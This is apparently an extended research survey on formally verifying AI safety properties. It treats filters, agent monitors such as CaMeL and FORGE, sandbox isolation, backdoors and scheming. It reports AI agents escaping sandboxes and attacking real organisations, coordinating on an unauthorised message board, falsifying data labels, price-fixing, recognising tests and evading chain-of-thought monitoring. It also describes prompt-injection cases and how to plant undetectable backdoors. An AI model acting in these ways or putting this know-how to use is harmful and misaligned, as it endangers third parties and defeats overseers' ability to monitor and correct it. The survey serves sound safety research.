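A proof against a class of attacks matters most if that class contains the easiest attack. Suppose an attacker needs an hour to find a string of gibberish that gets a request past the filter, or two days to find a rewording that does. Erase-and-check can rule out short added strings for requests its filter recognizes, which would increase the time the attacker needs from an hour to two days. If rewording took only half an hour, the attacker would already choose it, and the same proof would not slow them down.

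The uplift estimate depends on expert guesses about how many people will try and how long they will keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also say the argument is difficult to make for harms that take only a few requests.

### Replacing uplift with a rule about text

It is natural to look for a property that mentions only the model's output. One candidate is this specification:

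for every prompt, the system never releases a response that the oracle marks as dangerous

A wrapper can easily guarantee this by holding each response until the oracle has checked it and replacing any marked response with a refusal. As with constrained decoding, the guarantee holds for every prompt and any model weights. The whole difficulty is in building the oracle, which has to determine from text whether a response is dangerous.

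Companies already use filters of this kind. Fable's classifiers block most biology research tasks (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026), and this hinders legitimate researchers. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic says the safeguards are equally robust. A proof that the wrapper never releases marked text would have held before and after each change, even though the text that reached users changed considerably.

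Filters can also change without a new model release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports regular tests with 542 biology prompts. In early November, the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A certificate therefore has to specify the version of the oracle it covers.

### Harmless answers that combine into help

Suppose a chatbot knows which of a company's 64 employees is a confidential whistleblower, and an oracle rejects any reply that contains the person's name. A user asks whether the whistleblower works in the north office, then whether they joined before 2020, and so on. If each answer halves the list, six answers identify the person. The oracle accepts all six because none contains the name.

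*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) describes an automated version of this method, called a decomposition attack. A program splits a forbidden question into innocuous ones, puts them to a model and combines the answers. An oracle that reads whole conversations would catch some of these attacks, but it has no access to what the user asks from a second account, asks another company's model or finds in a library.

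The same text can also help one reader and not another. "Your third step is failing because the mixture is too warm" may be what someone stuck on that step needs, but it is useless to someone who can't do the first two. Anthropic's reviewers noticed that people who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. In the laboratory trial, models often gave novices the wrong materials for a cloning task, and the novices asked for the right ones about as often as people without models did. Experts are a concern too. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development.

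An oracle that reads only text must give the same verdict for both readers. Anthropic partly addresses this by offering vetted users Mythos, which has the same weights as Fable but looser safeguards. A specification could include the user's status, but a proof would then have to assume that the vetting was correct.

A proof that a model refuses one prompt doesn't stop a determined user, because it doesn't cover rewordings or translations of that prompt. Even a small risk on each prompt adds up over many attempts.

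### What sound bounds could still settle

None of this makes such proofs worthless. Compare the real system with an ideal one that never releases a response the oracle rejects. The two are identical until the first rejected response gets through, so a person's chance of causing harm can differ between them by at most the probability that this happens:

uplift ≤ P(a rejected response reaches the person) + (uplift from accepted responses alone)

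A formal guarantee can reduce the first term to zero, or to a small proven value, for every user and every jailbreak. Only the second term would then be in dispute. It includes individually harmless answers that together help an attacker, and any dangerous text that an attacker gets a fallible oracle to accept. Trials and expert panels could focus on what accepted responses enable people to do, without having to estimate how often the block fails.

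The case for proof is stronger when the dangerous information is a definite list of secrets, such as passwords or unpublished documents. A user can get around a filter that blocks only exact copies by asking for a password backwards. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* instead proposes bounding the expected amount of forbidden information that leaks over a limited number of questions. One way to enforce the bound is to return empty replies at random, with a probability that depends on how much a reply could leak in the worst case.

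Identifying the whistleblower among 64 employees takes six bits of information, one for each halving of the list. If the replies together reveal at most one bit on average, information theory limits the user's chance of naming the right person to about 31%, whatever they ask. A blind guess would be right 1.6% of the time.

Even this limit depends on what the user already knows. If they have narrowed the candidates to two people, a single bit identifies the whistleblower. For dangerous scientific knowledge, someone would also have to decide which facts to list, although many may already be in textbooks. How much the rest would help a particular person is still an empirical question.

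## Harmful agentic actions as a property to verify

Misuse uplift depends on what a person does with a model's answers, whereas an agent acts without that person in between. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a tool call, such as a command to send an email, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next call. The agent's environment is everything its tools can read or change, including files, accounts and other people's computers.

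### What a proof about an agent has to model

Write h for the text the agent has seen so far and s for the state of its environment. One turn of the loop is

- a = the model's choice of action, given h
- (s′, r) = the environment's next state and its reply, given s and a

and the software then adds r to h. A safety property says that no sequence of turns reaches a state in some set of bad states. As with the command to delete a draft, an action's effect depends on the state in which it runs, so a proof needs a mathematical description of the environment, as well as of whatever chooses or restricts the actions.

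Suppose an agent may spend at most €100, and the environment model is a single number, the total spent so far. A wrapper allows a payment p only if

total + p ≤ 100

The total starts at €0, and every permitted payment leaves it at or below €100. By induction, the total never exceeds €100, whatever the model writes. A rule that only capped each payment at €100 would let the agent spend €5,000 in fifty payments.

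This proof applies to the spending total in the wrapper's records, which can differ from real spending. If the bank charges a 2% fee that the records omit, real spending can reach €102. If the wrapper approves two €60 payments before it updates the total, spending can reach €120.

*Tether* (2026) automates proofs of this kind. The user supplies a policy, a starting state and a description of the bad states. A language model tries to prove, by induction on the sequence of actions, that the policy never lets the system reach a bad state, and Lean checks the proof. The result covers sequences of any length, but the states include only what the policy tracks.

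### Three different claims about safety

Imagine a security team's agent that can cut a computer off from the network. "The agent is safe" could mean any of the following.

| Claim | Example | What a proof would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| The network never chooses a harmful action | The model never proposes to cut off a computer that should stay connected | The weights and every text the agent might read |
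| The surrounding software blocks a listed action | No computer is cut off without the incident team's approval | The software, the list and the records it consults |
| The action is harmless in its real context | Cutting off this computer hurts nobody | The software, the environment and a definition of harm |

If the computer runs a hospital's patient monitors and the person who approved the action didn't know that, the action is harmful even though the software worked as intended.

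Existing proofs about agents mostly concern the software around the network. The closest results about the network's own choices are bounds for single prompts and statistical certificates for tool selection, neither of which covers every text an agent might read. Verifying whether an action is harmful in context would also require a complete description of the environment, which nobody has.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

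Many attacks on agents use prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed CaMeL in 2025 to stop these instructions from steering an agent. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts, which include two language models. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm".

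1. The privileged model reads the user's request, but none of the chat messages. It writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. The quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the chat messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address in a variable, and the privileged model never sees it.
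4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

If an attacker posts "forward all files to me" in the channel, the plan still has no step that forwards files. But an attacker could also post a false address for Bob, and the same plan would then send the message to the attacker. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also needs the policy, which might deny any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source. That rule would also block the message if Bob had posted his real address in the channel himself.

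*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee in two parts. The first, control-flow integrity, is that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can influence which of the plan's branches the program takes, but cannot add a new one. The second is that the system enforces the policy on every tool call.

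This does not prevent every harmful outcome. The privileged model may write a plan that doesn't match the user's request. If the plan is to pay an invoice when an email confirms the manager's approval, whoever writes the email can trigger the payment even though the system follows the plan.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter working as designed. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, the original CaMeL paper acknowledged its lack of formality as a limitation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) says that features the interpreter inherits from Python, such as letting a variable's type change while a program runs, make programs hard to analyze in advance and prevent strong guarantees about information flow.

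In practice, the design works well against known attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data agents read, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss in completed tasks "comparatively modest".

Checking policies only at each call can also waste work, because an agent whose plan lacks a required approval may run for a long time before the policy stops it. CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before it runs. It translates the program into a finite set of states and uses a model checker to examine every path through them. It can also check requirements that depend on more than one call, such as that every ticket the agent opens is eventually closed. To keep the number of states finite, it assumes that a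 loop might stop or continue after any pass, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. When a plan fails, the privileged model receives the offending path and tries to repair the plan.

### Why secure agents can form an insecure system

Companies increasingly have one agent delegate work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL's guarantee still holds in this setup by connecting three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. They asked the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications, and planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

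The database agent and the orchestrator both handled the planted text as untrusted data, but the orchestrator included the summary containing it in a request to the notification agent. That agent treats incoming requests as trusted instructions from its user, so its privileged model read the planted text and added the email to its plan. The system therefore sent the data outside even though each agent followed its own plan.

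Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask agents to do, control-flow integrity fails for any such hierarchy of two or more agents if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes untrusted values between agents through a separate channel that privileged models don't read.

On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, planted instructions succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. A developer might have concluded from the 0.2% alone that protecting each agent was enough. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly for the strongest models.

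### Policies that use an agent's history

An email to an outsider may be acceptable if it quotes a public report and unacceptable if it quotes a secret file, so a policy often needs to know what happened before the call. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE that records messages, tool calls and results in a graph of what may have influenced what. One of their rules is

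deny an email if (its recipient is external) and (untrusted input influenced it) and (sensitive data influenced it)

Influence passes along the graph, so the rule applies even if the secret reached the email through several intermediate steps. The rules are written in Datalog, a language in which every query on a finite set of facts has a definite answer.

FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor before taking effect and the monitor receives accurate facts. Palumbo and colleagues exclude mistakes in the policy, so the guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

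FORGE cautiously assumes that each message a model writes depends on everything in the history the model received. After an agent has read an untrusted document and a secret file in the same conversation, the rule above therefore blocks every email to an outsider, even one containing only "Thank you".

The table shows results on AgentDojo. In every row, the software also repeated the user's request to the agent as a reminder. The stricter policy in the last row is a form of information-flow control.

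| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| FORGE's policy based on influence | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Information-flow control | About the same as FORGE's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% |

If the monitor's two conditions held, the attacks in the remaining 0.9% used actions that the policy allowed. Enforcement doesn't always reduce task success, which rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on an airline customer-service benchmark where following the company's rules is part of the task. The check itself took less than a millisecond in the tests that reported its duration, but agents often did more work after a blocked action. Running times rose by about 6% on AgentDojo and by 35% to 104% in a small test of information-flow policies.

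*APPA* (2026) uses labels to track information. Each label consists of a set of permitted readers R and a level of trust t, and combining two pieces of information gives

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

If Ana and Ben may read one document and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. The summary is only as trustworthy as the less trusted document. Labels enforce these rules however the model behaves. The proof does not cover faulty external tools or timing leaks, in which someone learns a secret from how long an operation takes.

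All these systems need reliable records of where information came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tests monitors on harmful sequences of tool calls that are each ordinary on their own, and it treats such records as necessary for any rule that depends on an agent's history.

They also need someone to write the policy. A language model can translate a company's written rules into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that it may omit a condition or invent one. Yu (2026) points out in *NOMOS* that a monitor without judgment enforces such mistakes exactly as written. Yu's system therefore checks the translated rules before using them. During operation, it accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get a refund approved by claiming that the customer is eligible. Checking the rules can reveal contradictions among them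 but can't supply missing rules.

### Verified isolation

A monitor cannot catch actions that bypass it, so developers run agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments with limited outside connections. The software that enforces this isolation can also be formally verified. One precedent is seL4, a verified kernel, which is the core of an operating system.

The stated assumptions of such a proof are that the hardware behaves as the proof describes and that the people who set up the system grant only the access they intend. If they mistakenly connect a sandbox to the internet, the agent has internet access even though the proof about the kernel remains valid.

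### Two sandbox failures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents in sandboxes, with their usual safeguards reduced, to measure their ability to attack software. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service that did. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents still got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the service, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

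For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's premises studying the agents' behaviour for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigation did not assess how well the safeguards worked, so the explanation of how the sandbox failed comes from OpenAI alone.

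The sandbox depended on the package service doing only what OpenAI intended, and that assumption failed. Verifying the kernel underneath the sandbox would not have covered this, because a proof that an agent can contact only the package service does not limit what the service then does on the agent's behalf. A proof that the service sends requests only to approved addresses would have closed this route, but someone would have had to specify that requirement and verify the relevant code in another company's product.

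Even that proof would not have ruled out the message board, because the agents left their messages inside the service. To exclude it, the specification would have to require that nothing one agent does can affect what another reads. That requirement is hard to meet when the agents share a service that stores files.

Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left internet access open, so the models did not have to break out of the environment. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, with the same cause.

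Here the failed assumption was about configuration, so a verified kernel would have made no difference on its own. A useful component would have checked the configuration before the test started. It would have used the permitted connections to list every computer a sandbox could reach, directly or through others, and blocked the test if any were outside the exercise. This is a simple search, and its result is a proof as long as the list of connections matches the real network. Anthropic says it believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

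The models were asked to break into a computer, which is harmless if the machine is simulated but a crime if it belongs to a stranger. Anthropic at first attributed the attacks to the models' mistaken belief that the targets were simulated. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that they had been reckless.

In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. These rates come from tests, and proving a bound on them is far from feasible because the original runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours and BEAVER leaves many prompts unresolved even for short responses.

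Isolation also can't help when the agent is supposed to be online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. Preventing such actions would take a rule about which systems the agent may contact and what it may do on them.

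A proof about a configuration also no longer applies once the configuration changes. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together create a security gap, and recommends continuously testing whether security guarantees still hold.

### More capable agents and longer lists

These guarantees, like those of constrained decoding, don't depend on the model's intentions, so the proof about the €100 budget covers even a model that is trying to overspend. Instructions in a prompt don't guarantee compliance. In five trials by Palumbo and colleagues, an agent told not to leak data followed a planted instruction and sent secret plans to an outsider every time, but it never did so with FORGE. The agent used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model. Newer models may resist such instructions better, but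 the monitor's guarantee would apply to them unchanged.

The theorem about a monitor remains true as models improve, but a more capable agent is more likely to find a way around the monitor. The theorem's assumptions then fail, and it no longer applies. OpenAI says that its models can now find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems when safeguards are insufficient. This is a reason to verify the software that agents can reach, because if a proof rules out a class of flaws in that software, even a highly skilled agent can't exploit them.

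Nobody has worked out how to list the harmful actions. The budget proof is easy because it only has to check one number, the amount spent. An agent that can write and run programs has far more ways to cause harm. A rule that blocks the command for deleting files doesn't block a program that deletes them, and no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it will delete files. A monitor outside the program can still intercept each deletion as it happens, but somebody has to decide which deletions are harmful.

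A developer can instead list the permitted actions and block the rest. If the developer forgets an item, the agent becomes less useful but not less safe. This is practical for a customer-service agent with a dozen tools and a written rulebook. An agent that does general office work needs permission for almost everything an employee does on a computer, and most of those actions are harmful in some circumstances. With only 20 tools, there are 20^5, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five calls, before counting different recipients, files and amounts.

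Some harms involve no suspicious data. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 engaged in price-fixing in a simulated business, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. A business agent has to be able to set prices and write to other companies. A rule against sending secrets to outsiders under the influence of untrusted text would not stop it from agreeing prices with a rival. To block price-fixing, whoever writes the policy would have to anticipate it and define it in terms of the messages and prices that the monitor can read.

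## Deception as a property to verify

A model deceives its overseers if it systematically gives them false impressions that serve some end. A monitor can check an agent's payments and messages against a policy, but deception also involves what people come to believe because of those messages and why the model produces them.

Suppose a coding agent reports "All tests pass" when two tests have failed. There are several possible explanations:

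- Error: the agent ran the tests and misread the output.
- Invention: the agent never ran the tests and produced a likely sentence, much as models invent book titles.
- Reasoning that doesn't match the answer: the chain of thought notes the two failures, but the final message leaves them out. Such a mismatch can be accidental, like the drafts in BEAVER's tests that stopped before the insecure line.
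- Deception: the agent makes such reports when a failed test would cost it a reward and nobody is likely to check.

An oracle that reads only the report cannot tell the four apart, because that requires knowing what the agent would have reported in other circumstances, such as when someone was going to check.

Definitions disagree about whether deception requires intention. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, does not require it and counts any behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes in line with the system's objectives. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) requires that the speaker intentionally cause the listener's decision, that the listener have a false belief, and that the speaker not share that belief. Under its definition, a system believes something, roughly, if the system acts as if that thing were true and would respond if it changed. This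 works in a small game where a diagram shows every variable and cause. For a chatbot, the diagram would also have to include its users and their surroundings.

A wrapper around a model can easily guarantee one narrow kind of honesty. For example, whatever the prompt, it can block the sentence "All tests pass" unless the log records a passing run. This method can't check whether a research plan was the best the model could produce, because no log records that.

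### Three candidate specifications

| Specification | What someone must formalize | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| The output never contradicts what the model internally represents as true | What a text asserts, and how to read a belief from the network's internal values | Which internal values, if any, are beliefs |
| The model behaves the same in testing and in deployment | Pairs of inputs that differ only in signs of a test | What all the signs are, and which differences in behaviour are legitimate |
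| No hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour | The possible triggers, and what counts as a change | How to list triggers such as a date, a topic or a writing style |

A model could satisfy the first specification and still mislead people. "I ran the tests" may be true while leaving out that they failed.

For the second, BEAVER could compare a model's replies to two short prompts. If the probability of a bad reply is between 0.01 and 0.03 for the test version and between 0.02 and 0.05 for the deployment version, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.04. But a model that deceives people equally often in both settings also passes. A model that attacks a simulated computer when asked but refuses to attack a real one fails, even though its developer wanted that behavior.

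The third is closest to what verifiers already do. They could check a short list of triggers one by one, but they couldn't check every possible trigger this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens.

### What behavioural certificates miss

One model might always report test results accurately, while another does so unless the prompt contains a certain phrase. If none of the prompts covered by a proof contain that phrase, the proof holds for both models and cannot distinguish them.

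Robustness certificates can't rule out deception, because an agent that replies "All tests pass" to every rewording of "Did the tests pass?" is perfectly robust, whether or not the tests passed. A bound on the probability of false replies would help only if the oracle used to judge whether replies are true were accurate.

### How to plant an undetectable backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's output. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company wants to sell loan applicants small changes that guarantee approval.

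Their first construction uses digital signatures. The company holds a secret key that produces a signature for any message. Anyone can check a signature with a matching public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one. The company then adds a small circuit to the classifier:

1. The circuit treats most of the application as a message and its least significant digits as a possible signature.
2. If the signature is valid, the circuit sets the output to whatever the company wants.
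3. Otherwise the original classifier decides.

If each message has one valid signature of 256 bits, random bits trigger the backdoor with a probability of about 10^-77. A cleverer search won't help, because finding such an input would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

This construction works for any classifier. The backdoor is black-box undetectable, meaning that no efficient tester who sees only inputs and outputs can tell it is there. Someone who examines the weights might notice the circuit, which is not disguised, but could not feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor.

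The second construction is white-box undetectable, so even a tester who has all the weights and the training data cannot detect it. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer. These numbers contain a faint pattern along a secret direction, and adding a secret vector to an input changes the output. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the tampering is undetectable in two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer of random weights. One applies cosines (random Fourier features), and the other replaces negative numbers with zero. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices and hidden patterns in graphs are hard.

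This makes certification difficult. Suppose honest training always produced a robust classifier of one of these kinds, and a backdoored copy had a nearby misclassified version of every input. A sound verifier must refuse to certify the copy as robust. If the verifier is also efficient, it must almost always refuse the honest classifier too, even though that classifier is robust, because otherwise its verdicts would reveal the backdoor.

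### Which networks the results cover

If a transformer classifier comes from an untrusted developer, no efficient testing of its inputs and outputs can rule out a trigger planted with the signature construction. The 2022 white-box theorems do not cover transformers, which have many layers of trained weights, and neither construction covers generated text. The theorems assume a trainer who plants the backdoor on purpose. They don't show that ordinary training produces one, or that any deployed model contains one.

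Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, extend the results to networks that a developer obfuscates before release with a cryptographic method that makes a program unreadable without changing what it computes. Their version for language models also needs a way to hide messages in ordinary text. They describe the constructions as purely theoretical.

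*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. The backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. Honest and backdoored weights follow nearly the same distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power can barely tell them apart. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that, in the 2022 cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find misclassified inputs even better than the backdoor's, a weakness Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them.

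The evidence is weaker for networks closer to those in use. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in trained image classifiers, including a Vision Transformer. None of the five defences they tested removed the backdoors without ruining the model. The researchers conjecture, but do not prove, that the backdoors are undetectable.

| Result | Networks covered | What the tester sees | Basis |
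|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Inputs and outputs | Proof under a cryptographic assumption |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random weights | Two kinds with one hidden layer | All weights | Proof under hardness assumptions |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks | All weights | Proof under stronger cryptographic assumptions |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | All weights | Proof |
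| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | All weights | Conjecture and experiments |

Eggen and colleagues also describe a result by Draguns and others, who build cryptography into a transformer language model's weights so that no efficient attacker can trigger a backdoor without the key, even with full access to the model. The backdoor isn't fully hidden, so an inspector might find suspicious machinery without being able to discover what it does.

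### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to remove undetectable backdoors by using properties of the correct answers. For example, suppose the correct function f satisfies f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, with numbers that wrap around as on a clock. The defender picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each input on its own is random, so an attacker can't steer it towards the trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is right at least 98% of the time for every x, including the trigger.

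Open-ended conversation has no obvious rule this simple linking the right answer about one test run to the right answers about other runs chosen at random.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies the general problem as a game in which an attacker changes a function's behaviour on a randomly chosen trigger. An efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions, but if secure obfuscation is possible, none exists for the class of all circuits of moderate size. An efficient defence for transformers would therefore have to use some property of transformers beyond their being circuits of moderate size.

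### The scheming safety case of 2024

A deliberate saboteur is only one possible source of deception. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, addressed models that covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not intend, which they call scheming. They were writing when the best publicly known agents could manage tasks that take people up to half an hour. They divide the risk into three factors:

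P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(causes harm, if it schemes)

A developer can argue that the first factor is low because the model lacks the reasoning ability needed to scheme. It can argue that the third is low because the model is incapable of serious harm or because control measures would stop it. Balesni and colleagues thought that arguments about the second factor, the model's goals, were too immature to support a safety case. A cautious developer would therefore set the second factor to 1, so once a model is able to scheme, the safety case depends entirely on the third.

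Their worked example is an imaginary agent that prepares training data for other models. Tests show that it can scheme, and when told to poison the data it succeeds about half the time, so both inability arguments fail and the developer turns to control. The developer first has a weaker, trusted model monitor the agent, but a red team shows that this monitor misses subtle sabotage. The developer then uses a copy of the agent's model as the monitor. Because the two copies might collude, the software paraphrases the agent's outputs before the monitor reads them.

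Developers can gather more evidence about the model's goals by offering it fake opportunities to misbehave, called honeypots. A scheming model might decline them because it suspects a test or considers the risk too high. It might also act on only one opportunity in 10,000. A thousand honeypots would then have about a 90% chance of catching nothing, but a million real opportunities would lead to about 100 harmful acts.

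Balesni and colleagues proposed monitoring a model's chain of thought to show that the model isn't pretending during such tests. This works only if the model can't disguise its reasoning or keep it out of the chain of thought. They said many of the assumptions behind their arguments had not been confidently satisfied. Later evidence bears directly on two of those assumptions.

### Whether models recognize tests

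The first is that models behave in tests as they would elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version of the model over three days. At a high reasoning setting, 41.1% of Astra's chains of thought mentioned being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's true rate on that task is about 0.1% to 0.3%. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often recognized tests and the testing time was short. The interval is valid for that test, but it is weak evidence of how Astra would behave when it did not think it was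 being tested.

OpenAI tried to correct for the models' awareness of being tested by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, or 53% fewer for Astra. Mentions of being tested appeared in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. On tasks where neither model mentioned it, Astra had about 57% fewer flagged runs. This suggests that awareness doesn't explain the improvement, but the correction misses any awareness that the models didn't write down.

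Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out real inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of danger.

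These inaccuracies also undermine the second candidate specification, which compares test and deployment inputs. The inputs in each pair must differ only in their signs of a test, but a model may notice signs that the people constructing the pairs missed.

### How far people can rely on the chain of thought

The second assumption is that a model's reasoning is visible. Gizmodo reported that a mid-2025 paper with several OpenAI co-authors called chains of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says that the model's chains of thought are less informative than Sol's, and that developers need auditing methods that go beyond them.

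OpenAI measures a model's monitorability by asking a second model, the monitor, questions about what the first model did. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a task and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint influenced the answer. Astra scored lower than Sol at most chain lengths when the monitor read only the chain of thought or read everything, but higher when the monitor saw only the model's actions. Astra's lower scores came mostly from shorter chains that left out the evidence, including some that were empty or nearly empty. In some tests the difference remained at longer lengths because the chain contained a seemingly independent reason for an answer that the researchers' change had influenced.

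Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. According to OpenAI, the institute's results suggest that it may now handle tasks about ten times as long this way. OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to, and says that most of its evidence for reduced monitorability comes from tests that give this instruction.

Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes its internal vectors through the same layers repeatedly. Some outside experts fear that other companies will take the technique further, until a model's reasoning steps are completely opaque. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI is fairly sure that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

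A formal rule about the chain of thought would not solve the problem, because a model that writes nothing satisfies the rule "the chain of thought never states a plan to deceive".

### Honesty as a property of internal representations

If the text is unreliable, the remaining hope is to verify the first candidate specification by finding what the network represents as true. Suppose researchers find a direction w such that, when the model considers a statement, multiplying its internal vector h by w gives a positive score for "true" and a negative one for "false". The specification could then be

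for every covered input, if the output asserts a statement, then w·h > 0 for that statement

The score is a linear function of h, as a classifier's margin is. Bound propagation could therefore in principle prove a property like this for a small network and a small set of inputs, but showing that w measures belief is harder.

Researchers would normally find w from statements that people have labelled true or false. These labels record whether a statement is true, not whether the model believes it. If the model believes a wrong date, a correct measure of its beliefs should disagree with the label. The direction might also track what most people think, which matches the truth for "Paris is the capital of France" but not for a popular myth. The specification would therefore need an independent definition of belief and evidence that the network uses this representation to decide what to do.

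Balesni and colleagues suggested testing such detectors on models that researchers have trained to scheme, where the right answer is known. They described interpretability arguments as mostly unvalidated at the time. Success on those models would also be evidence from samples, and a model that came to scheme in some other way might represent its plans differently.

Published proofs are far from showing that a model is honest. Compact proofs use an explanation of a network's internal workings, but only for simple tasks whose right answer is easy to define. A proof of honesty would have to cover a much larger network and an open-ended range of statements, and it would first require a definition of belief precise enough to check against the weights.

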